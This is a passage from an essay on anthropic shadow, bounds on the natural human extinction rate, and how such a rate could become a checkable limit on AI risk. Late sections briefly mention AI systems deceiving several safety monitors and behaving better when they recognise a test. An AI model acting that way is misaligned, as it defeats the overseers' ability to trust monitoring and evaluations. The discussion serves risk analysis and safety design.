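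In the anthropic shadow model, people underestimate natural hazards, so a limit on AI risk set at their estimate would be stricter than they intended. With an η of 5.5, a limit meant to equal the natural risk from supereruptions would be 5.5 times lower than that risk. A cautious regulator could accept that. But a developer could cite the same factor to ask for a looser limit, and could add that a more dangerous world is a reason to build protective AI sooner. Without the survival bounds, a regulator would need evidence from outside human history to answer either argument.

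For disasters that would sterilise the whole planet, even a strong anthropic shadow may change the risk estimate little. Turchin imagines a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core that has an even chance of exploding and ending life in any 100 million years. The Earth would have had a 1 in 35 trillion chance of surviving for 4.5 billion years, but the present risk would be 7 × 10^-9 per year. If the explosion has an even chance of happening in any 10 million years instead, the chance of survival falls to 1 in 10^135 and the yearly risk rises to 7 × 10^-8, which is still less than a tenth of Toby Ord's estimate for all natural causes. Turchin expects that in most plausible cases the shadow would shorten the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which leaves millions of years.

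He is more worried that human activity could set off a long-overdue disaster, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon. His main example is greenhouse warming that runs out of control past an unknown threshold. Such a disaster would count as man-made, so it would not raise a ceiling based on natural risk.

Researchers also disagree about whether any correction is needed. Tegmark and Bostrom, Ćirković and colleagues, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues all take the existence of observers as given and then ask what the rest of the evidence adds. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects that step in all three papers. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe several competing rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Under one, a person's existence supports theories that made it more likely. Under another, people should reason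 as if they had been picked at random from a population of observers, but that rule does not specify who belongs to the population.

### Evidence from outside the shadow

Extinction rates for other mammals are much less affected by survivorship bias, since the loss of one species to a competitor or a change in habitat rarely affects whether people exist millions of years later. These rates are less useful for estimating the risk of worldwide disasters, because a catastrophe that killed every large mammal would also have left no people to study the fossils.

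The Moon provides a better check on impacts, because asteroids can hit it without harming anyone on Earth. In 2010, Ćirković and colleagues thought that researchers could not yet date enough lunar craters, and that most of the large ones came from an unusual bombardment about 4 billion years ago. Researchers have since found a way to date younger craters from how strongly they glow at night. According to Science News' *The moon's craters suggest Earth hasn't erased lots of past impacts*, researchers mapped all 111 lunar craters wider than 10 km and less than a billion years old. Their ages and sizes closely matched those of 38 large craters on stable parts of Earth.

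If there were a strong anthropic shadow over impacts of this size, Earth should have fewer recent craters than the Moon's history would predict. The two records match, which is evidence against such a shadow. But an asteroid makes a crater many times its width, so most of these craters came from objects too small to threaten human extinction. The comparison tells us much less about impacts large enough to kill everyone, because there are very few of them on either body.

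Telescopes avoid the problem more completely, because they show the asteroids that are in orbit now. Ćirković and colleagues accept that such surveys matter more than craters for estimating the danger, apart from a faint possibility that many dark objects have gone unseen. Astronomers can also count exploding stars in other galaxies, and use the stars near the Sun to estimate how often a star might pass too close. Other planetary systems can show whether the Earth's history is typical. The nearby star Tau Ceti is about twice as old as the Sun but appears to have about ten times as much comet and asteroid material, so any Earth-like planet there probably suffers far more impacts.

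A limit based on asteroids could therefore hold even under a strong selection effect, since it need not rely on craters or on human survival. A limit based on all natural causes is more vulnerable to this effect. Geologists estimate the frequency of supereruptions from the Earth's own ash and lava, and no other planet has both comparable volcanoes and a population to threaten. There is also no record from beyond the Earth of diseases that might kill everyone.

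## The argument that survivorship does not bias the estimate

Thomas argues that the anthropic shadow makes no difference to estimates of risk. Survivors can therefore treat their own history like any other record, and they don't need evidence from outside the shadow, such as asteroid surveys and lunar craters. If he is right, the bounds on the natural extinction rate, μ, need no correction, even under the fixed-time model of observerhood that made them disappear.

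Thomas starts from the principle that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence. A standard example of a selection effect seems to contradict this. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, which gives her little or no evidence about smaller fish. He then supposes that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and that Sarah knows this. The wide holes are now good evidence that the pond contains no small fish, although she still could not have caught one.

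In a second example, David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet, because he would probably have found ten such centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If he had chosen ten young people at random from those who eat the diet, and all had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for it. The dispute about the shadow is largely about which of these two groups humanity resembles.

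### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

Thomas considers a simplified history of the Earth. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack belongs to the nth generation, where n is large. He knows Q but not P. From the geological record he learns that eruptions came before a fraction f of the generations so far, and that life survived them all. Thomas thinks Jack should become confident that P is close to f, just as someone who flips a coin many times becomes confident that its chance of landing heads is close to the observed frequency.

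Jack could never have found a fatal eruption in his past, which might bias his estimate of P. Thomas therefore introduces Jill, who lives on Mars at the same time as Jack, faces no risk of extinction, and learns all about the history of the Earth. Jill would have existed even if an eruption had ended life on Earth, so there is no anthropic shadow from her point of view. If the shadow matters, she and Jack should arrive at different estimates of P.

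But the two can share nearly all their evidence. Both know how eruptions work, how often they have happened, what Q is, and that Jack is the nth Earthling and Jill the nth Martian. The main difference is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. This could affect their estimates only if being Jack rather than Jill were more likely under some values of P than under others. Thomas sees no reason to think it is, because their shared evidence leaves the same two possibilities whatever the value of P. He also denies that Jack can take the absence of fatal eruptions for granted, because Jack has to learn that he lives on Earth and could not have known in advance that he wasn't Jill.

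Thomas uses another coin example to show that Jill should trust the observed frequency. Jacob flips a coin n times, and each time it lands heads, his dog barks with probability 1 − Q. The coin lands heads k times and the dog never barks. Given k heads, the probability of silence is Q^k whatever the coin's bias, so once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the bias from the dog. Heads represent eruptions, and barks represent fatal eruptions.

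The same reasoning applies to disasters that nobody could survive. Ćirković and his co-authors said people should have no confidence in historical estimates of such events. Thomas compares a long history without one to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row. Anyone who saw this would conclude that the chance of heads is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero is probably too low, but that is equally true for the coin, where survivorship plays no part.

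If Jill had searched thousands of planets for one that still had inhabitants, as David searched for centenarians, she would have found one however dangerous eruptions were. In Thomas's story, she does no such search, and Earth is simply the neighbouring planet.

### Why the factor of 5.5 is not a correction

In the original example of the shadow, P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, so survivors find eruptions in only about one period in 11 and the true probability is 5.5 times higher. Thomas accepts this arithmetic, but it describes what someone who already knew P should expect to find. Jack has the opposite problem, because he knows the frequency and wants to find P. Thomas's solution consists of three claims:

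1. Long survival is evidence that the rate of potentially fatal eruptions is low.
2. Given that life has survived, the observed frequency is evidence of a true rate higher than that frequency.
3. These effects cancel, so the whole record supports a rate close to the observed frequency.

A short history shows the cancellation. Suppose 11 periods have passed with exactly one eruption, Q is 1/10, and Jack is choosing between P = 1/2 and P = 1/11.

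| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Rate it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | Lower, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | Higher, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | Lower, by 72 to 1 |

The combined evidence favours the lower rate by 72 to 1, the same ratio that one eruption in 11 periods would give if eruptions were harmless. Taken alone, the middle row makes the frequency of 1/11 seem to point to a true rate of 1/2, but it doesn't show how rarely a planet with such a high rate would last 11 periods.

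The cancellation is exact for any values. The probability of surviving n periods is (1 − P + PQ)^n. The probability of finding k eruptions, given survival, has the same expression as its denominator, so multiplying the two removes it and leaves:

P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

We then multiply this by the number of ways to arrange k eruptions among n periods. Neither that number nor Q^k depends on P, so the relative likelihood of any two values of P is the same as for an ordinary coin.

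Thomas describes the mistaken correction as base-rate neglect. Doctors make a similar error if they rule out a disease after a negative test without considering how likely the patient was to have it beforehand. In the eruption example, the neglected information is that a long-lived planet probably has a low eruption rate.

His result removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain because the record is short. The observed frequency is reliable only when n is large, and there are very few Toba-sized eruptions from which to estimate a rate.

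### The bound on human extinction

Thomas applies the same reasoning to the bounds drawn from 200,000 years of human survival. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues corrected for selection, they took as given that the lineage's lifespan, T, exceeds S, the time at which observers appear.

Thomas objects that T > S is itself evidence about μ, since a lineage with a high extinction rate would probably die before it produced any observers. People also know something more specific, which is that observers have already appeared and humanity is still here after t years. The likelihood of all this evidence is:

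L**(μ) = P(T ≥ t and S ≤ t)

= P(S ≤ t, given that T ≥ t) × P(T ≥ t)

= F(t) × e^(-μt)

Here F(t) is the probability that a lineage has produced observers by time t if it survives that long. For natural hazards, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already assumed that the timing of observerhood is independent of the timing of extinction, so F(t) is the same for every value of μ. It therefore cancels when a rate is compared with the reference rate, μ₀:

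r = (F(t) × e^(-μt)) ÷ (F(t) × e^(-μ₀t)) = e^(-μt) ÷ e^(-μ₀t)

This is the original formula for relative likelihood, so the bounds of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 stay the same. They hold whether observers were almost certain to appear within 200,000 years or had only a one in a trillion chance.

Suppose, as in the fixed-time model, that observerhood takes exactly 190,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would then count only the last 10,000 years as evidence. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving those years is 37%, which gives no reason to reject the rate. But the chance of surviving the first 190,000 years is about 1 in 180 million. Thomas counts all 200,000 years, and the chance of surviving them is the product of the two, about 1 in 485 million.

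He grants that human observers may have needed a long history, but people can only discover this through sciences such as biology and archaeology. This need for a long history, together with the fact that observers exist, implies that their ancestors survived for a long time, which is good evidence of a low extinction rate. The bound does not change even if observers appeared only 50 years ago, as Turchin holds, because the probability that they would appear at that time replaces F(t) and is also independent of μ.

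The independence assumption is easier to challenge than the algebra. Some dangers may help produce observers, as the impact that killed the dinosaurs probably did. Turchin suggests that intelligence is more likely to evolve in a changing, unstable climate. Suppose a lineage with a dangerously high μ were ten times as likely to have produced observers by now as one with the reference rate. The bounds would then loosen from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 43,000, and from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. These changes are much smaller than those in the fixed-time model.

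Thomas's method gives a stricter bound on the rate of vacuum collapse than Tegmark and Bostrom's, which was designed to avoid the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's late formation to rule out an average interval below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence. Thomas uses the whole 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, which raises the minimum to about 4.5 billion years at the same confidence level.

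### What the argument assumes about one's own existence

Thomas's comparison with coins relies on the principle that someone who knows a coin's chance of landing heads should assign that probability to heads. The principle sounds trivial, but it is controversial when the outcome affects how many people exist.

Suppose Jacob has forgotten who he is. He thinks a world of 10 people and a world of 100 are equally likely, and he knows that each includes one person called Jacob. If he is equally likely to be anyone in his world, his chance of being Jacob is one in ten in the smaller world and one in a hundred in the larger. When he learns his name, the odds he gives the smaller world should rise tenfold. If a coin toss decided how many people would exist, his odds could match the coin's known odds before or after he learned his name, but not both.

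Thomas requires them to match in normal situations, where people know who they are, and doesn't worry about what this implies for someone with total amnesia. He thinks it would be unfortunate if ordinary reasoning about chance depended on speculation about what one's own existence shows. He acknowledges that this is likely to be controversial. Other writers begin with a general rule for reasoning from one's own existence, usually one of these:

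- **The self-sampling assumption.** People should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in their world, or from some narrower group called the reference class. A world's population doesn't affect its probability in advance, as long as it has at least one observer.
- **The self-indication assumption.** People should treat their existence as evidence for worlds with more observers. A world with twice the population starts out twice as likely, other things being equal.

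These rules disagree about the doomsday argument, which uses a person's place in the order of human births to predict how many humans there will ever be. Suppose the total will be either 1 billion or 1 trillion, with equal probability, and you are among the first billion. Under self-sampling, your place in the order is 1,000 times more likely if the total is 1 billion, so the odds favor the smaller total, and therefore an earlier extinction, by 1,000 to 1. Under self-indication, the larger total starts with a 1,000 to 1 advantage because it contains more people, which cancels this effect and leaves the odds even.

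Each rule has awkward consequences. Self-sampling lets people predict an early end to humanity from little more than their place in history. Self-indication leads to the presumptuous philosopher problem, which is strongly favoring any theory in which the universe contains very many people.

Jessica Taylor showed in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023) that neither rule supports the anthropic shadow in the simple case of one inhabited world, though Taylor had expected self-sampling to support it. Taylor considered whether people living after the Cold War can learn anything from having avoided nuclear extinction. In the example, a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. A billion people live before it and, if humanity survives, another billion live afterwards.

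High and low risk were equally likely at the outset, and humanity had a 1% chance of surviving the Cold War if the risk was high and a 90% chance if it was low. Under self-sampling, someone living after the war can rule out every history in which humanity died out. Half of all people live after the war in either surviving history, so the odds become 90 to 1 in favour of low risk. Self-indication gives the same odds because the surviving histories have equal populations. If the anthropic shadow were real, the odds would have stayed even.

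The rules can still disagree when different futures remain possible. In an example from the economist Philip Trammell, the yearly risk of extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal probability, and someone finds that humanity has reached its second year. If humanity can last no more than two years, both rules reduce the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36%. If a third year is possible, self-indication still gives 36% but self-sampling gives 40%, because a longer future makes it less likely that a random person would live in year two. Survival is evidence against the higher risk in every case, and the extra 4 percentage points under self-sampling come from the doomsday argument.

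### Attempts to rescue the shadow

Some defenders of the anthropic shadow would treat their own existence as certain, since nobody can observe their own non-existence. Toby Crisford tests this in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival were no evidence about which gun the player had picked, the player would have no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. But players who always keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while players who always switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

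Commenting on Crisford's essay, Jonas Moss at first defended the idea that the survivor learns nothing. He later accepted that it is incoherent to treat survival as certain when learning about a risk but uncertain when deciding whether to take it again. He was still uncomfortable pretending that anyone could have observed non-existence. His discomfort is understandable, but a player can know that they might have died without imagining what it would be like to observe it.

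Cosmologists face a similar choice when they ask why the universe has conditions that allow life. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that people should not be surprised to see a world compatible with their existence, but argues that this does not explain why any world with life exists. If existence could never be evidence, life-permitting conditions could not support a multiverse over a single universe.

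Crisford thinks a defence of the shadow is more promising if the universe has many inhabited planets. However high the extinction rate is, some planets will probably survive for as long as the Earth has, so it is unsurprising that someone can look back on such a history. If people should regard themselves as randomly drawn from everyone living at the same point in their planet's history, they can learn nothing about the rate from their own survival. They are then like the centenarians David chose because they had survived.

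The defence fails if the reference class also includes observers who live earlier. On dangerous planets most observers live early, so an observer who lives late in a planet's history has evidence that the planet is safe. Crisford shows that the wider class removes the anthropic shadow but leaves the doomsday argument in place. The self-indication assumption removes both. It is also unclear what "the same point" means for aliens. It might be 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or 100,000 years after they began to use language.

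More recent work gives this narrow reference class little support. Brewer and colleagues propose Full Indexical Conditioning, which multiplies the probability that a person with exactly your memories exists by the probability of selecting that person from all observers. In their example, a woman named Alice has spent her life in a cell and knows only that she was born in Wales. If she considers every split of the combined population of Wales and the United States equally likely, her birthplace raises the probability that Wales has the larger population from 1/2 to 3/4. Using Britain and North America as the groups instead changes the formula but not her conclusion.

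They argue that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough for the question. A class that excludes everyone at other points in history seems too small for a question about how long species survive. They also count survival as evidence, since a person's memories can exist only if their species lasted long enough to produce them. However, the selection step can reintroduce the doomsday argument.

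In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) reaches a view close to Thomas's by a different argument. He argues that the logic of observation selection applies to any set of things subject to uncertain selection, and that treating it as special to observers bypasses established methods in probability. This fits Thomas's coin example, in which the mathematics is the same for a barking dog as for a fatal eruption.

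Some people still defend the anthropic shadow, but their best argument now depends on using a particular reference class in a universe with many inhabited planets. The original papers did not argue for that class. Trammell doubts that anyone endorses the kind of rule needed for survivors to learn nothing from having survived, and suspects that most people would find its consequences stranger than those of the self-sampling or self-indication assumptions.

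### Turchin's fragile world

Turchin, writing before Thomas, accepts that self-indication is a strong argument against extreme versions of the shadow, such as a vacuum collapse every 10,000 years. But he thinks a weaker shadow remains, perhaps causing us to underestimate the risk by a factor of ten. One reason is that dangerous planets may be far more common than safe ones. He imagines 10,000 planets that each have a 1% chance of survival and 10 that are certain to survive. Observers would then exist on 100 dangerous planets and 10 safe ones, so an observer probably lives on a dangerous planet.

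The calculation is sound, but it doesn't show that survival is uninformative. Dangerous planets outnumbered safe ones by 1,000 to 1 at the start and by only 10 to 1 among the survivors, so survival moved the odds towards safety by a factor of 100, as Thomas would expect. Most surviving planets are still dangerous because the calculation assumes that dangerous planets were so common to begin with. Someone with good evidence for that assumption should use it as a prior, but it is no reason to correct the survival record.

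Turchin also argues that some danger may be unavoidable on any planet that produces intelligent life. Impacts may have brought the Earth water and created the Moon, and they later cleared the way for mammals. If planets need frequent impacts to be habitable, self-indication cannot favour planets without them. This argument again concerns the prior range of possible rates, and astronomers can test it by counting asteroids.

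He is mainly concerned that a small human action could set off a long-overdue disaster, a situation he calls anthropic fragility. A risk that looks minor in the historical record could then be very large once people interfere.

Turchin's central example is a moist greenhouse, a hot and humid climate about 45°C warmer than today's that he assumes would cause human extinction. The Earth has been as much as 15°C warmer in the past without tipping into this state. Taken at face value, that history suggests the threshold is between 15°C and 45°C of warming. Turchin divides those figures by ten to allow for the anthropic shadow, which gives a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C that warming could reach this century.

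The division by ten is the weakest step. Turchin derives it from his estimate of how much the anthropic shadow would shorten the Earth's habitable future, and assumes that fragility grows in proportion. If Thomas is right, neither adjustment has a basis. Turchin says that rapid warming 55 million years ago may have had a 99% chance of running out of control, and that people could only have observed the lucky outcome. But survival would then have had only a 1% chance, so it would be about 100 times more likely on a theory in which the planet was safe.

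A narrower version of the warning still holds. Turchin points out that carbon dioxide is now rising unusually fast, and that by some estimates deposits of frozen methane are ten times larger than they were 55 million years ago. Past warming may therefore be a poor guide to present warming. He makes a similar point about particle colliders, whose products can be at rest relative to the Earth, while those of cosmic rays keep moving at close to the speed of light. These are reasons to doubt that the old record applies to new conditions. They don't depend on survivorship, since they would apply equally to an observer on Mars, who would have been there to see the Earth's record however it turned out.

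### How much the bound changes

The table applies each view to the same 200,000 years of survival, using the reference rate of 10^-8 per year. The self-sampling rows assume a steady population and only natural dangers.

| View of the evidence | Bound at relative likelihood 1 in 10 | Bound at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, Thomas or self-indication | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues: one extremely slow step | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
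| Self-sampling from all observers, one inhabited planet | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Self-sampling from all observers, many similar planets | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 8,600 |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues: fixed wait of 190,000 years | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 720 |
| Fixed wait of 200,000 years, or sampling only from observers at the same point in history | None | None |

With one inhabited planet, the likelihood under self-sampling is the average of 1/T over all lifespans T long enough to include the present. Low extinction rates lead to long futures, which make a random observer less likely to live now. Self-sampling therefore lowers the likelihood of very low rates, and the bounds in those rows depend on the reference rate.

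The doomsday effect also concerns extinction from any cause. If man-made dangers were likely to end humanity soon anyway, every remaining possibility would have a similar total population. On a single inhabited planet, self-sampling would then give nearly the same bound on natural risk as Thomas does.

Apart from the rows with a fixed wait or a narrow reference class, the bounds differ by less than a factor of two at the stricter standard and by a factor of about five at the 1 in 10 standard. Both differences are smaller than the tenfold difference between using the record of *Homo sapiens* and that of the whole genus. Evan Hubinger's estimate of AI risk, over 1% per year, exceeds every bound in the table, so the claim that such a risk is greater than the natural extinction risk fails only if survival is no evidence at all.

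Thomas's argument matters more for limits based on particular hazards, because it removes the multiplier of 5.5 that a developer could otherwise cite to ask for a looser limit. The developer would instead need geological evidence that eruptions are more frequent, or other evidence that they are more likely to kill everyone.

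## Turning a natural rate into a limit an AI system can be checked against

Suppose governments settle the arguments about the natural extinction rate and adopt a figure as the most extinction risk that AI may add. They might choose 1 in 870,000 per year, the strictest headline bound from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, or 10^-8 per year, the limit Stuart Russell favours. To check an AI system against either figure, a verifier would still need a maximum probability for that system, the period it covers, and a definition of the event.

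### The time period

Natural risk is roughly steady from one century to the next. AI risk may be concentrated in a few years, for instance when developers first build systems that outperform people at almost everything. Suppose that one such project carries a single 1% risk of extinction and no risk afterwards. In its own year, the project exceeds the limit of 1 in 870,000 by a factor of 8,700. Averaged over the next 8,700 years, the risk is:

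0.01 ÷ 8,700 years = 1.15 × 10^-6 per year, or 1 in 870,000

The project now "meets" the limit, although people alive today would bear all of the risk and the safe years that offset it would run until about the year 10,700. Any one-off risk can meet any yearly limit if the averaging period is long enough:

| One-off extinction risk | Years needed to meet 1 in 14,000 | Years needed to meet 1 in 870,000 | Years needed to meet 10^-8 |
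|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14 | 870 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 140 | 8,700 | 1 million |
| 10% | 1,400 | 87,000 | 10 million |

A usable limit therefore has to fix the period in advance. Capping the risk in every single year is the strictest option. A ten-year cap is more flexible, but a developer could use up the whole decade's allowance at once. An eighty-year cap has some logic, because it compares the AI risk with the natural risk a person faces over a lifetime. At a natural rate of 1 in 870,000 per year, it would allow a total risk of about 1 in 11,000. Even at the loosest bound, 1 in 14,000 per year, it would allow only 0.57%, so the 1% project would fail under any averaging period up to eighty years.

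The limit also needs a rule for which year a risk counts toward. A company could release a system in 2027 whose copies can no longer be recalled by the time they become most dangerous in 2035. If risk counts toward the year when people would die, the release looks harmless in 2027. Counting all the future risk toward the year of the decision fixes this, but someone then has to forecast that risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers it hard to bound the risk of losing control of AI even over a few months, because nobody knows whether systems that improve themselves will suddenly become far more capable.

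### Dividing the allowance

A limit of 1 in 870,000 per year allows all AI systems together to add an extinction risk of about 1.1 × 10^-5 over ten years. If 100 systems share this equally, each gets 1.1 × 10^-7, or about 1 in 8.7 million, for the whole decade. Some safety checks apply to single requests, so each system's share may need to be divided again by the number of requests it handles. The last column below assumes a million requests a day per system.

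| Yearly limit | All AI, ten years | Each of 100 systems, ten years | Each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-7 | 3 × 10^-17 |
| 10^-8 | 10^-7 | 10^-9 | 3 × 10^-19 |

Equal shares are simple, but they depend on what counts as a system. If every new version of a model gets its own share, a developer can increase its allowance by releasing more versions. If each company gets one share, a firm with a single narrow product is allowed as much risk as one that runs half the world's AI agents.

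Adding up the shares gives a cautious estimate of the total risk, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. It may be too cautious. If all 100 systems shared a flaw and would fail together, the total risk would be only 1.1 × 10^-7, a hundredth of the allowance. But the sum is reliable only if the estimate for each system accounts for the others. Two AI agents that are safe alone could be dangerous when they compete or cooperate. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover all relevant future effects of the AI system "and its environment", and the environment of a widely used system would include the other 99.

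### Disasters short of extinction

These allowances cover only human extinction. A regulator who wanted matching limits for smaller disasters could turn to the historical rates in Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*: 2% per year for events that kill at least 1% of humanity, and 0.2% per year for events that kill 10%. If AI were allowed to add a risk equal to the first of these rates, the expected deaths at today's population would be:

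0.02 × 1% × 8.2 billion = 1.64 million per year

An extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 per year means about 9,400 expected deaths a year. Holding expected deaths at that level would limit disasters that kill 10% of humanity to 1 in 87,000 per year and those that kill 1% to 1 in 8,700. The historical rates are 174 times higher. At those rates, each kind of disaster means about 1.6 million expected deaths a year, more than die on the world's roads. The figure is the same for both because 10% disasters are ten times rarer and ten times deadlier. If the limit for 10% disasters were set at their historical rate, about 1 in 500 per year, a system with a 1 in 600 chance each year of killing 820 million people would pass.

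Extracting a purely natural rate from this record would be difficult. Steinhardt's longer list of 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity includes only three natural disasters, and many of the events had several causes, as when a cooler climate led to famine and political turmoil.

The record has other weaknesses as a standard. Catastrophes seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, which Steinhardt attributes to better reporting. If historians discovered more medieval famines, a limit based on the full record would become looser. The world has been unusually calm since about 1960, but that is weak evidence of a lower rate, because even at 2% per year, the chance of no such event in 65 years would be 27%.

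Steinhardt found that the frequency of disasters killing more than 1% of humanity is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share killed. Extending this pattern to 100% gives an extinction rate of 1 in 5,000 per year. At that rate, humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving 200,000 years. Either the pattern stops holding before extinction, or the centuries since 1500 have been far more dangerous than the rest of human history. Historical disasters and natural extinction therefore cannot simply be treated as two points on one societal risk curve.

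Permanent loss of control has no past rate. A regulator could treat it as equivalent to extinction and apply the same number, but that would require a judgement about how bad it is, which the comparison with asteroids was supposed to make unnecessary. The regulator would also need a formal definition of loss of control. Extinction is fairly easy to define, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise in general. They suggest using several specifications at once where no single one is adequate.

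### When the safety argument is wrong

Nobody can measure an extinction risk of 10^-7 by trial and error. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, so its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Even that conclusion is generous, since a car that failed on average once per million miles would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. A bound on extinction risk has to come from an argument about how the world works, which may contain a mistake.

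Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the calculated risk is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possible flaw.

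The effect could be larger for AI. Suppose a verifier proves that a system's extinction risk over ten years is 10^-9 according to its world model. There is a 10^-3 chance that the model is wrong in some important way, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if so:

10^-9 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10^-5

The possibility of error raises the risk 10,000-fold. Under the limit of 1 in 870,000 per year, this one system uses 87% of the decade's allowance for all AI, which is 87 times its own share. The system would fit within its share only if the chance of an important error were below 1 in 87,000, or below 1 in 10 million under the stricter limit of 10^-8 per year.

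An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a model-based estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. The main strangelet calculation for Brookhaven's collider took around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the calculation.

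A safety case for advanced AI would presumably get more attention than an ordinary paper, but the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test also knew the stakes were high. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reactions of lithium-7. The fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them.

The 1% chance of catastrophe is also a guess. Disaster is unlikely even if a collider's safety argument fails, because it would require physics that nobody has observed. If an AI system's safety argument fails, people can rely only on their general view of how dangerous such systems are. Someone who puts that danger at 10% would add 10^-4 in the example above, instead of 10^-5.

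Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. A computer-checked proof would remove most errors of calculation, but it would do little to correct a world model that leaves out an important way for people or machines to behave. The Castle Bravo model had a similar flaw: it left out lithium-7, which perfect arithmetic would not have corrected.

The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom argued that its safety argument was flawed because it ignored survivorship. If Thomas is right about survivorship, their correction was unnecessary. Either way, capable physicists or philosophers published an unsound argument about a risk to the whole planet.

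The objection that an error could just as easily mean a lower risk holds for moderate risks, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. A more serious objection is that no argument could ever pass. Ord and colleagues answer that an estimate can rest on several independent arguments, so that it still has support if one fails. If two arguments each have a 10^-3 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 10^-6. If the chance of catastrophe is then 1%, the added risk falls to 10^-8. This fits within a share of 1.1 × 10^-7 but is ten times too high for a share of 10^-9.

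Physicists used this approach for the risk that the Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole. They argued that such black holes would evaporate, and that any stable ones would probably carry an electric charge. They also argued that if stable, neutral ones could quickly consume the Earth, they would already have destroyed many of the stars we observe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 at an Oxford conference. Layered arguments justify much more confidence than a single one, but the chance that all of them contain errors must be far greater than 10^-40.

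Independence is harder to achieve with AI. If their misses were independent, two monitors that each miss one dangerous action in 3,000 would together miss about one in 9 million, which is just enough for a share of 1.1 × 10^-7. But if the second monitor misses 1% of the actions that get past the first, the combined rate is 1 in 300,000, which is 29 times too high. An AI system that can deceive one monitor may well be able to deceive another built in a similar way.

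### Replies from guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues expect errors in the world model, so they want it to overstate possible harm wherever feasible. They also allow a set of models instead of just one. A guarantee that holds for every model in the set fails only if reality is worse than all of them. They also want the models to allow for Knightian uncertainty, which people cannot express as a probability.

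These measures reduce the chance of a dangerous error, but nobody has shown that they reduce it to 1 in 87,000. A sufficiently pessimistic model would also rule out useful systems along with dangerous ones. The stronger reply is that ordinary testing depends on worse assumptions. Testers must assume that the system will meet similar situations after release and that it doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. The first assumption is doubtful because powerful AI is likely to create new situations by changing the world around it.

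Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade. That roughly sixtyfold improvement is a good reason to want a theory of AI safety. But the natural anchors are far more demanding. Modern bridges still fail thousands of times more often than an AI system's share would allow, although a bridge failure is a much smaller disaster.

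In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Yoshua Bengio proposes checking each action just before the AI takes it. Many hypotheses about the world may fit the data so far, and the AI doesn't know which is true. The guardrail searches for one that is plausible but pessimistic about the proposed action, and uses the probability of harm under that hypothesis as an upper bound. If the bound is too high, the guardrail blocks the action. This addresses part of the problem Ord and colleagues raised, because safety no longer depends on having picked the right model.

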